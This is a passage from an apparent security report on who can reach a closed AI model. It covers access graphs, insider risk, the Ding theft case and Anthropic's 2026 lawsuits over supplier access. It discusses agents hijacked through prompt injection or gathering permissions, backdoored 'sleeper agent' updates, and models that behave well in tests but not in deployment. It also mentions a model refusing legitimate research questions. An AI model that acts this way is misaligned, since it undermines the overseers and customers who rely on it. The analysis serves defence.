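An administrator who can take rights from Ann can also pass rights to her, even if Ann has no power over the administrator. Suppose Ann creates a folder and keeps full rights over it. The administrator takes from Ann the right to put things in the folder, then places the right to copy the weights there. Ann can then take that right out of the folder.

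If everyone cooperates, a single link between two departments can let them share access. The sharing test counts the people who could get access if everyone colluded, which in a well-connected company could be nearly the whole staff. That count is too pessimistic to help much in deciding whose powers to cut.

Snyder's definition of theft is closer to what an owner needs to know. In a theft, someone gains a right without any of its original holders granting it, although those holders may help in other ways, perhaps because they were tricked. Theft is possible when the thief can get the take right over something that already has the right being stolen. The ability to reset an operator's password works much like a take right over the operator's account, so each member of the help desk in the example could commit theft alone.

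Snyder also gave a way to find the smallest number of people who must act for an access right to pass from one person to another. That number should be reported with the count, because 29 people who can each copy the weights alone pose a greater risk than 29 who can do it only in pairs. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, also used this number to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft.

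The take-grant test is fast because it uses fixed rules, but these leave out much of what real systems do. For example, they cannot express a permission that expires on Friday. An owner can treat that permission as permanent and accept a count that is too high.

In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop calls an abstract protection model "safe" if a right or information cannot spread in it, and calls a real system "secure" only if it also implements such a model correctly. Few people ever prove that a system is secure. Bishop also uses rules, which he and Snyder had introduced earlier, for information that moves while everyone's rights stay the same, as when someone with permission to read a document shows it to someone without. The AI system's answers can spread in the same way. Any of the 79 people who can send a prompt can ask a question for someone else, so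 a graph of accounts cannot give a useful count of the people who can obtain an answer.

### Heat-ray: login chains in one large organisation

The invented company had 89 people and a graph that would fit on a sheet of paper. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) built the same kind of graph for a real, unnamed organisation. Their data covered eight and a half days in March 2007 and included 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups (sets of accounts that share permissions), connected by 4,516,176 edges.

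They were studying what they called identity snowball attacks. When someone logs in to a computer, the computer usually receives the authority to act for that person elsewhere. An attacker who controls the computer can use that authority too. If the person administers other machines, the attacker can take control of those, then use the authority of other people logged in there to reach more machines.

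Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random from those where somebody had logged in. From 981 of them, an attacker could have reached more than 1,000 others. They kept exact figures above 1,000 confidential, so the true reach may have been much larger.

Heat-ray, their program, then proposed edges to remove. In the first round, the researchers accepted 78 changes, of which nine withdrew administrative powers from large groups, some with thousands of members, and 69 dealt with automated scripts. The number of sampled machines with a reach above 1,000 fell from 981 to 453 after that round and to 41 after ten rounds, a reduction of 96%. These reductions are on the graph, and the paper does not report a second measurement of the live network. The researchers judged which changes the organisation could make without stopping people from working, using guidelines they had developed with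 its administrators.

Simple rules did much worse than a search of the whole graph. Dunagan and colleagues tried removing administrative powers from 167 groups that had both many members and many machines, which left 503 of the 1,000 machines with a large reach. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left 776. Applying both rules together still left 240. An edge that looks harmless on its own may join two large parts of the graph.

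The measurement counts only four kinds of edge (logins, group memberships, and administrative powers held by accounts or by groups), so it misses every route through a software flaw or a stolen disk. It also overstates an attacker's reach, because it ignores when people logged in and in effect assumes that they will return to the same machines. The researchers also tested the opposite assumption, that no login recurs and that its authority disappears at once. In the median case an attacker could still have reached over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days, so the alarming result does not depend on assuming that people return.

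The data are nearly twenty years old and come from one organisation, so the figure of 981 should not be applied to a weapons laboratory or to any company today. It is relevant to closed models that use the organisation's ordinary login system, because that system's help desk and administrators then add their own chains. Newer public figures of this kind are scarce. The method has spread widely, and *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) calls it standard practice in enterprise security. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and tools such as BloodHound can draw its graph automatically.

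Organisations have good reason not to publish their results because, as Dunagan and colleagues point out, an attacker could use the data behind such a graph to plan an attack on the network. The owner of a closed model should guard its reach graph about as carefully as its logs.

### Why the count is a lower bound

If someone has checked that every edge in a graph works, the search gives a lower bound on the number of people who can reach the system. Everyone it finds has a real route, but others may have routes missing from the graph, such as shared passwords, keys kept by former staff, or undiscovered software flaws. The graph can also omit whole groups, such as a contractor's staff, one of whom reportedly helped outsiders get into Mythos Preview.

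A single missing edge can change the count substantially. If the company in the example had forgotten that the help desk could reset operators' accounts, it would have counted 17 people from the start instead of 29, and the number would have looked just as exact. If a general IT desk of 40 people could also reset the backup administrators' accounts, the true number would be 69.

Unchecked edges cause the opposite error, an overcount, because a permission may have lapsed or a firewall may block the connection it depends on. An estimate based on documents alone could therefore be too high or too low. The owner can correct it by testing the edges, starting with those that add the most people.

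Logs are an easy way to check the graph for missing edges. If anyone outside the 29 has ever opened the file that holds the weights, the graph lacks an edge. Finding no such person doesn't mean the graph is complete, because most people with a route never use it.

The 29 people found are a lower bound, which is enough to disprove a claim that only four people can copy the weights. The search may have missed others, so a security plan that depends on the number being small should allow for them.

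### Service accounts and AI agents

A service account is an account that a program uses, for example to make nightly backups. The search counts only people, so it leaves the account out, but many people can gain access through it. Anyone who can edit the program, read its stored password or control a machine where it logs in has an edge to the account. If 15 programmers could edit the backup program in the example, the number of people who can copy the weights would rise from 29 to 44.

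Some scripts in the Heat-ray data logged in to many machines with a single powerful account, so control of any one of those machines could lead to control of all the rest. Dunagan and colleagues suggested that a script should instead create a temporary account on each machine, with administrative rights on that machine only, and delete it afterwards. Changing one existing script this way took them fewer than 20 lines of new code.

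An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, enters the graph in a similar way. Its outgoing edges are its tools' permissions. Its incoming edges are harder to list, because an agent can take instructions from anyone whose text it reads. That includes its users, anyone who can edit its system prompt and, where prompt injection works, whoever wrote the outside documents it reads.

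An agent's permissions can also allow more than their names suggest. *SoK* (2025), a paper on how agents use their permissions, gives the example of an agent allowed to read email, which could summarise meeting notes or pick out password-reset links. In a reach graph, an agent with access to an operator's mailbox may therefore need an edge to the operator's account.

Suppose the company lets an agent use an operator's account to tidy up files, and all 60 users can send it requests. If each of them could persuade the agent to copy the weights, the count would rise from 29 to all 89. No one can be sure in advance that the agent would refuse every such request, so it makes sense to report both numbers, 29 without the agent and 89 in the worst case.

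Recent work suggests that predicting the agent's choices will not settle which number is right. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that no algorithm can predict whether an agent with a general computer will run a given dangerous program. With limits on memory and time, the problem becomes decidable but remains intractable, much as in the 1976 results. *SoK* goes further and concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. This is too strong for access, because an owner can list what an agent's credentials allow without predicting what the agent will do with them. However, an agent that can write and run its own code might find routes not on the list.

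Franco and Gershenson also argue that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. One agent might be able to read secret files but not send anything out, while another can send messages out but not read anything secret. If the first can write to the second, the contents of the files can leak. A reach graph makes this path easy to see, whereas approving each agent separately would miss it.

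When agents hand work to other agents, the graph can grow without anyone deciding that it should. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes work on systems in which an agent can pass on no more access than it has, so an agent with access to ten files can pass on access to those ten or fewer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent may be competent to use a permission but a poor judge of who else should have it. The right to pass on permissions is the grant right of the take-grant model, applied to agents. If a deployment withholds this right from its agents, it will be easier to count who can reach the system.

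Standards for this are at an early stage. According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, has begun work on trusted interactions between agents, and a centre at the US standards agency NIST has proposed a demonstration project on agents' identity, permissions and logs.

Counting people also requires a record of who is responsible for each agent. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a chain of delegation should lead back to a human and be recorded in a form that people can interpret, including what was authorised at each step and under what conditions. If a closed system's log shows only that "the agent" opened the weights file, anyone who can instruct the agent could have been responsible.

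## Insiders: who they are and how likely one is to do harm

If 29 people could copy a model's weights, the chance that one of them does so depends on who they are, what could turn one of them against the organisation, and how often this happens. Reliable rates are scarce, and risk estimates based on published figures can differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Who counts as an insider

The standard definitions of an insider are based on access rather than employment, so they include many people who are not employees. CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has studied insiders since 2001. Its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) defines an insider as someone who "has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets". *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency,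 CISA, also includes people with knowledge of an organisation's resources, including those who know its prices or business strategy.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person whom an organisation has trusted with access to things it values, and who betrays that trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Under this definition, an honest administrator is not an insider. CERT and CISA instead count everyone with access as an insider and treat harm as a possibility. Their access-based definition is more useful for a closed deployment, because an owner can list the people with access but not those who will misuse it.

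The contractor's employee who reportedly helped outsiders use Mythos Preview was an insider by any of these definitions, although Anthropic was not the employer. Counting contractors as insiders matters because they may not go through the checks that a personnel department runs on new and departing employees.

A supplier's engineer who comes to repair a server is an insider for as long as his badge or account works, and CISA names vendors and repair staff as insiders. An engineer who wrote the serving software but never had access to the site fits only CISA's wider definition. He belongs in the threat model because he may know the software's weak points better than anyone on the staff, but he counts as a person with access only if he has a way to reach the system.

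The words "or had" in CERT's definition cover a former employee whose account still works. The organisation stopped trusting this person with its systems on their last day of work, but they can still log in. So can a former employee who remembers a shared password, even if the organisation has closed every personal account.

CERT's official wording refers to an "individual" and CISA's to a "person", so neither fits an AI agent with staff-level access. Martin and Mercer would replace "person" with "entity". Some regulators already treat models as potential insiders. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to guard against insider threats, including models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage. Their framework treats misbehaving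 models and human insiders separately, partly because a company can publish more about misbehaving models without helping an attacker.

### Malicious, careless, coerced and impersonated insiders

A malicious insider intends harm, whether for money, out of a grievance or on behalf of someone else. A careless insider causes harm unintentionally, and CISA divides this group into negligent people, who know the rules and ignore them, and people who make honest mistakes. A coerced insider acts knowingly but under pressure, such as blackmail. An impersonated insider plays no part in the harm, which an outsider does using that person's account or badge.

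CISA's list has no separate category for coercion or impersonation. Its "third-party" category describes the insider's employer rather than the behaviour, so a contractor who loses a drive falls into two categories. Martin and Mercer avoid some of this overlap by rating insiders on separate scales, including how deliberate the harm is and how far an outsider directs it.

The four kinds call for different controls. A smart card makes impersonation harder but doesn't hinder its rightful owner. Background checks may reveal debts that make someone easy to pressure, but they can't prevent an outsider from stealing that person's password. A confidential way to report threats mainly helps people whom someone is trying to coerce. Narrow access limits the damage in all four cases, so it is a good place to start when the owner doesn't know which kind to expect.

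### Two cases at AI companies

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed unapproved changes to the system prompt for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change and had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the answers around the clock.

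If Babuschkin's account is right, the February change was careless, or at least well meant. The May change is harder to classify because xAI did not name the person or give a motive. Members of the public noticed Grok's odd behaviour both times. A closed system has far fewer people to notice a bad edit. Its operator could partly make up for this by showing every change to the system prompt to an auditor who cannot edit it.

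Linwei Ding's case has a longer public record. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google between about May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. The trade secrets concerned the chips, networking hardware and software of Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights.

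Reports differ on how much Linwei Ding took. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said at trial that he took more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. Neither number is a good measure of the damage, since one file may be worth more than all the others.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, but let the theft convictions stand. The Department of Justice's description of the case as the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI is therefore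 out of date. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

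Ding had worked at Google for three years before the thefts began, so a check at hiring could not have found them. He was still employed there in December 2023, about 19 months after the first thefts, and then resigned. Prosecutors said that an intern had used his badge while he was in China, which made him appear to be in the office. Badge logs record only where a badge is used, so Google would have needed to compare them with another source to learn where Ding was.

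Lawyers for a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets argued that a wide range of employees and contractors had access to many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence. But if the claim was accurate, many other people could have taken the same documents, and Google was relying on all of them to be honest.

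### An AI agent as an insider

Martin and Mercer argue that some of what organisations have learned about untrustworthy staff also applies to AI. An organisation that lets an agent read its files and run its programs depends on how the agent behaves, much as it does with a new employee. The agent might arrive with a harmful tendency from its training, or acquire one later when someone edits its prompts. Outsiders might also direct it through planted text, as a foreign state directs a recruit.

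The comparison is most useful for privilege creep, the gradual build-up of access when people change jobs and keep their old permissions. Suppose an agent receives access to an archive in January, permission to run code in March and access to an operator's mailbox in June. Each request may have been reasonable, but the agent now has a combination of permissions that nobody would have approved all at once. Martin and Mercer add that an agent could encourage this by persuading a manager that it needs more access to finish its work.

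Public safety frameworks do little to show that anyone would notice an AI agent's permissions gradually drifting. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI developer using companies' public documents and applicable laws. They found named controls, such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but no named owner of the access policy that these controls enforce. Reviewers checked changes one at a time, so a slow drift could pass unnoticed. The documents also identified someone who could expand a deployment, but nobody who could shrink it. Companies may well have such people without saying so publicly. A closed deployment can address this with little effort by having one named person review all of an agent's permissions together, on a fixed date, and remove those it no longer needs.

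Organisations use some personnel security measures before they trust someone and others afterwards. Martin and Mercer look for equivalents of both for AI agents. Before deployment, tests of honesty and ability could replace an interview, and a model card, the developer's description of a model and its test results, could serve as a CV. After deployment, the organisation could monitor the agent's actions and have models from other companies check its work.

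The analogy between models and human insiders is weakest on motive. Vetting officers look for debts, grievances and suspicious contacts, none of which a model has in the ordinary sense. Martin and Mercer accept that their examples of AI insiders, including a model that traded on inside information in an experiment, can be explained without human-like intent to deceive. Because a model's motives are hard to read, there is another reason to follow the rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues and judge the model by what it could do.

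Accountability also does not carry over well from people to models. A person may hold back for fear of prison or of losing a job, but it is unclear what would hold a model meaningfully accountable. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the outsiders who might manipulate the model instead. A model also has no criminal record to check. Martin and Mercer propose that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute might keep one, but each new version of a model could behave differently from the earlier version that the record describes.

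There is also very little evidence from personnel security to transfer to AI systems. Martin and Mercer concede that many personnel security practices have limited research support, and that there is no body of knowledge about AI psychology comparable to that about human psychology. They say few AI insiders are known partly because nobody was looking for them. Anthropic later found incidents in its own test records, which makes that explanation more plausible.

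Models are easier to vet than people in one respect, because an evaluator can put a model through thousands of staged temptations, which no employee would tolerate. However, Delaney and colleagues warn that models may behave well during evaluations and pursue different goals in deployment, so good results are only partly reassuring.

### The chance that at least one person does harm

Suppose each of n people has a probability p of doing serious harm in a given year, and that they act independently. Each person does no harm with probability 1 − p, so the probability that nobody does harm is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The probability that at least one person does harm is therefore 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

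| Chance per person per year | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

All four values of p are illustrative. If p is 0.1%, a group of 1,000 trustworthy-looking people has a 63% chance of containing someone who does serious harm within the year. The same formula covers longer periods if p stays the same and anyone who leaves is replaced, so 100 people over ten years have the same 63% chance.

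The least realistic assumption is that insiders act independently. A round of dismissals can anger many people at once, and a foreign recruiter may approach one employee after another until somebody agrees. In the extreme case where everyone acts together or nobody does, the chance of harm is p, however large the group. A hundred AI agents running on the same model may be closer to this extreme than a hundred people are, because they share the same weights. Harm would then be rarer than if they acted independently, but all hundred might cause it at the same time.

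In a less extreme example of correlation, 100 people each have a p of 0.05% in nine years out of ten and 0.55% in the tenth, when the organisation is cutting jobs. The average p is still 0.1%. The chance of at least one harmful act, averaged over the years, falls only from 9.5% to 8.6%, but in the bad year it is 42%, so an owner who plans around the average will be badly prepared for that year.

The chance that somebody does harm changes little if p varies from person to person but its average stays the same. Suppose 99 people have a p of 0.05% and the last has a p of about 5%, so that the average is again 0.1%. That chance is then 9.6%, almost the same as when everyone has the same p. Removing the high-risk person's access would halve it, while removing anyone else's would barely change it, but the owner rarely knows who the high-risk person is.

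The value of p also changes over a person's time at work. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became harmful after they joined, and Ding fits this pattern. In CERT's collection of cases, the most common sources of stress were being dismissed (375 incidents) and resigning (245), compared with 55 for a change of position within the organisation. The collection leaves out everyone who left peacefully, so these figures don't show that a typical leaver is dangerous.

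The formula also assumes that one person can do the harm alone. Requiring two people to approve an action changes the calculation, because both would have to cooperate in the harm or one would have to deceive the other.

### Known rates and what they leave out

Espionage is probably the best-documented kind of insider harm. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a study for the US Defense Department, covers just over 200 people, or about three a year. Roughly 4 million Americans hold security clearances, which would put the rate below one in a million per year. This is only an order of magnitude, because some of the spies had no clearance and the number of clearances has changed over time. More importantly, the study covers only known spies, so the true rate is unknown and could be many times higher.

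CERT's collection contains over 3,000 cases from a much wider range of offences. It cannot be used to calculate the share of insiders who do harm, because nobody knows how many people worked at the affected organisations without doing any. It also includes only cases in which a court convicted someone or found them liable. Ding's thefts meet that criterion, but the edits to Grok's prompt would not, since no conviction or civil judgment against the people who made them is publicly known. Many organisations would rather dismiss a careless or dishonest employee than explain the matter in court, so those cases are missing too.

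Surveys produce much higher numbers. In a Ponemon Institute survey cited by Gardner and colleagues, 60% of organisations had at least 20 insider incidents a year. For a company of 10,000 people, 20 incidents would be 0.2% per person a year, more than two thousand times the rate from espionage cases. But Ponemon surveyed only organisations that had already suffered an insider incident, and its sponsors were companies that sell security products. Most of the incidents were careless acts, and some involved outsiders with stolen logins. The survey is therefore some evidence of the cost of mistakes, but very little evidence of how often someone steals on purpose.

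The 2017 US State of Cybercrime Survey, sponsored by the security company Forcepoint, is even harder to use. Respondents knew or suspected that insiders had caused 20% of electronic crime events. This is a share of incidents rather than a rate per person, so it would rise if an organisation got better at keeping outsiders out. A sponsor that sells security products also has little reason to separate a lost laptop from a stolen model, because a wider definition makes the problem look bigger.

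None of this gives a reliable p for staff around a closed AI model. Weights may be more tempting than most company secrets, which would raise p, but a weapons laboratory vets its staff more strictly than an ordinary employer, which would lower it. The formula is better for comparing arrangements than for predicting disasters, because when the result is small, it is almost exactly n times p. Cutting the number of people with access by 40% therefore cuts the risk by about 40% whatever p is, provided the people who lose access are no more honest than the rest.

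### Which insiders developers say they can stop

Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's security standards. Anthropic says it excluded them because defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. The report is several months old, and Anthropic's defences may have improved since.

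By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, states that safeguards "need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models, meaning those whose goals differ from their developers'. Setting this requirement doesn't show that OpenAI has met it or is better protected than Anthropic. The passage of Google DeepMind's framework that Delaney and colleagues cite is about models that might undermine human control when a company uses them internally.

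Anthropic's admission matters to anyone who receives weights from a developer, because a sealed network protects a copy only after it arrives. If the developer also keeps the same model on its own machines, a capable insider there could steal it without going near the customer's site.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, retrain it or reach its weights, and how many can use versions with fewer safety filters. These separate counts would be much more informative than a single headcount. The researchers would keep the reports confidential because the details could help a malicious insider. This is reasonable, but it leaves customers and the public unable to check the numbers.

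### Screening, monitoring and removing access

Screening can confirm applicants' identities and expose criminal records, false work histories or known ties to a hostile organisation. It works best against people who join to do harm, whom Martin and Mercer describe as the less common kind of insider. They also report that practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs of emerging risk. Traits such as narcissism are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

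Because serious harm is rare, even an accurate test would flag mostly innocent people. If one of 1,000 employees will do serious harm, a test that catches 90% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag about 51 people on average, of whom about 50 are innocent. An organisation can reasonably use such a result to decide whom to talk to, but not whom to dismiss. Real tests are probably much worse than this one. Even excellent vetting leaves some risk, and Delaney and colleagues single out foreign agents as particularly hard to catch.

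Monitoring can detect changes that happen after hiring, and it may deter people who know that someone checks the logs. It works best for actions that people rarely have a legitimate reason to take. For example, hardly anyone needs to copy a model's weights once it is running, so a program can raise an alarm whenever someone does. Misuse is harder to detect in questions to the model, because a researcher gathering material for a foreign state may ask much the same things as an honest colleague. Careless acts are often easier to detect because the person doesn't try to hide them.

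Monitoring staff also has drawbacks. It collects personal data, and Gardner and colleagues discuss the legal limits on this, including the EU rule that an organisation should collect no more than it needs. They also report that insider misbehaviour is less common where employees feel that their organisation supports them. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be careful with surveillance that makes people feel like suspects.

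Removing access promptly is the cheapest of the three measures and requires no judgement about anyone's character. If 15 of 100 people leave each year and the organisation takes 30 days to close an account, an average of 1.2 former staff can still log in at any moment. Closing accounts within a day reduces this to 0.04. Removal also has to cover shared passwords, room keys, credentials stored in scripts and any agents that run under the leaver's name. The same applies to contractors, so somebody has to tell the operator when a contractor's employee moves to another job.

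Revoking access promptly when someone leaves does not stop them from taking files before they give notice. Ding had stored Google's files in a personal account in 2022 and 2023, and he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Closing his work account on his last day would not have recovered them.

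## Whether the supplier can still reach a model it has handed over

An organisation can shut out most former employees by closing their accounts and changing shared passwords. This works less well on a supplier. Because the supplier trained the model and usually makes the next version, it can affect how the model behaves without an account on the customer's network.

A supplier might keep three powers after it hands a model over. It could act on the running model, for example by changing a setting or shutting it down. It could see how people use the model, through their prompts, the answers or the logs. It could also have influence through what it trained into the model before delivery and what it puts into the next version.

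A supplier can have live access, sight or influence without having the others. If it receives weekly usage statistics, it has some sight but cannot change anything. If it delivers a model on a drive and never hears about it again, it has only influence. On a reach graph, live access and sight appear as edges from the supplier's staff to the customer's system, so the customer can look for and remove them. Removing them does not affect influence, which comes from what the supplier did before the model arrived.

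### What Anthropic could reach at the Pentagon

The best public evidence about these powers comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic brought against the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department to use the model for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

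Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's access in some detail. The government either accepted the following points or offered no evidence against them.

Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Department or to one of its main contractors. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. Anthropic also cannot see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy is therefore "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

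Anthropic keeps some influence because it trains every new version. Each new version replaces the old model entirely rather than patching it. The Department and outside cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The Department decides when to deploy.

Lin's findings come from a summary judgment rather than a security audit. In a summary judgment, a court rules without a trial because no important fact is in dispute, and a fact can be undisputed simply because one side brought no evidence against it. Much of the technical account comes from declarations by two Anthropic executives, chiefly Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, and the order describes no independent inspection of the machines. Lin wrote that she did not need Ramasamy's declaration to conclude that the designation broke the statute, so she did not need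 to test everything in it.

Anthropic had an interest in saying that it had no access. But the Department controls its own systems, had good reason to look for a hidden connection, and told the court that it was auditing Anthropic's technology for intrusions. It did not claim to have found any. This makes Anthropic's denial of live access fairly credible, though not proven.

The findings are also limited to Anthropic, although the cloud providers that host Claude Gov are suppliers too. A host's administrators could presumably switch off the machines even if Anthropic could not. The findings do not apply to the commercial version of Claude, where Anthropic's safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

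### From a shut-off to a poisoned update

The government gave its reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The memorandum's argument, as the government revised it in court, has four premises.

| Premise | The government's support for it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate | Nobody can fully inspect how a model reaches its answers | This applies to every supplier's models, as the government conceded |
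| Anthropic could make Claude fail when the military needs it | At first: by disabling or altering it during an operation. Later: by hiding a change in a new version | Anthropic has no live access, and the Department tests and approves new versions |
| Anthropic might actually do this | It insisted on its two limits, criticised the Department in public, and questioned the use of Claude in one operation | Open disagreement is poor evidence of secret sabotage |
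| Only exclusion would reduce the risk enough | A failure during an operation could cost lives | The record discusses no milder measure, and the Department could simply have stopped buying Claude |

The second premise changed within weeks. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or even shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" an update by secretly training harmful behaviour into it. The government now wrote that live access was "not DoW's true concern". The memorandum had mentioned hidden changes in new versions from the start, but as a secondary point. Lin treated the shift as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext.

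Even so, the later argument, about poisoned updates, is stronger. A poisoned update would arrive in a delivery that the customer wants, so an air gap would not keep it out, whereas a shut-off needs a connection that nobody has shown to exist.

How well testing protects the customer depends on what the supplier has hidden. Suppose a new version does something harmful on one in 10,000 realistic prompts, at random. A customer who tries 5,000 prompts has a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour, and one who tries 30,000 has a 95% chance. A saboteur would more likely tie the harm to a rare trigger that testers wouldn't think to try. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic researchers, showed that this is possible by training models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably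 remove the behaviour.

Lin found only that the government had offered no evidence that the Department's tests would miss a vulnerability, not that the tests would catch such a trigger. That is enough to win a lawsuit, but it should not reassure anyone running a weapons system. A customer can improve its chances of catching a trigger by keeping the old version available, running both versions on the same tasks and investigating where they differ. It can also give the new version few permissions at first to limit the damage a hidden fault could do.

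Lin's other reply was that many suppliers of defence software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. This is a strong objection to singling out Anthropic, but it does not show that the risk is small. A customer who accepts the objection has reason to test every supplier's updates more thoroughly.

Motive is then the only part of the argument specific to Anthropic, and it was the weakest part of the government's case. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed him that the two sides were "very close here". It's hard to see why an official would write this to a company he expected to sabotage his systems.

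Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the D.C. case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander may indeed not know in advance whether a model will refuse a task. But a supplier that announces its limits, unlike one that secretly sabotages its model, gives the customer something to test for or a reason to buy elsewhere.

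### The parallel case in Washington

The second court reached the opposite result without finding that Anthropic had more access. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted 2-1 to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

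Most of the difference between the California and D.C. cases lies in the wording of the statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case is about what an "adversary" may do to a system, while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person". The D.C. majority concluded that the second law requires no hostile intent. It reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how the product functions by training Claude to refuse certain uses, even if it does so "with noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have required malice.

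The two courts also weighed the same events differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. Lin discussed such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is good evidence that a model's training can get in a customer's way, but it provides little evidence about whether a supplier would obstruct a customer on purpose.

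Both rulings rest on the premise that Anthropic cannot access the running model. They differ on whether influence through training is enough to exclude a supplier.

The litigation was still under way in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast.

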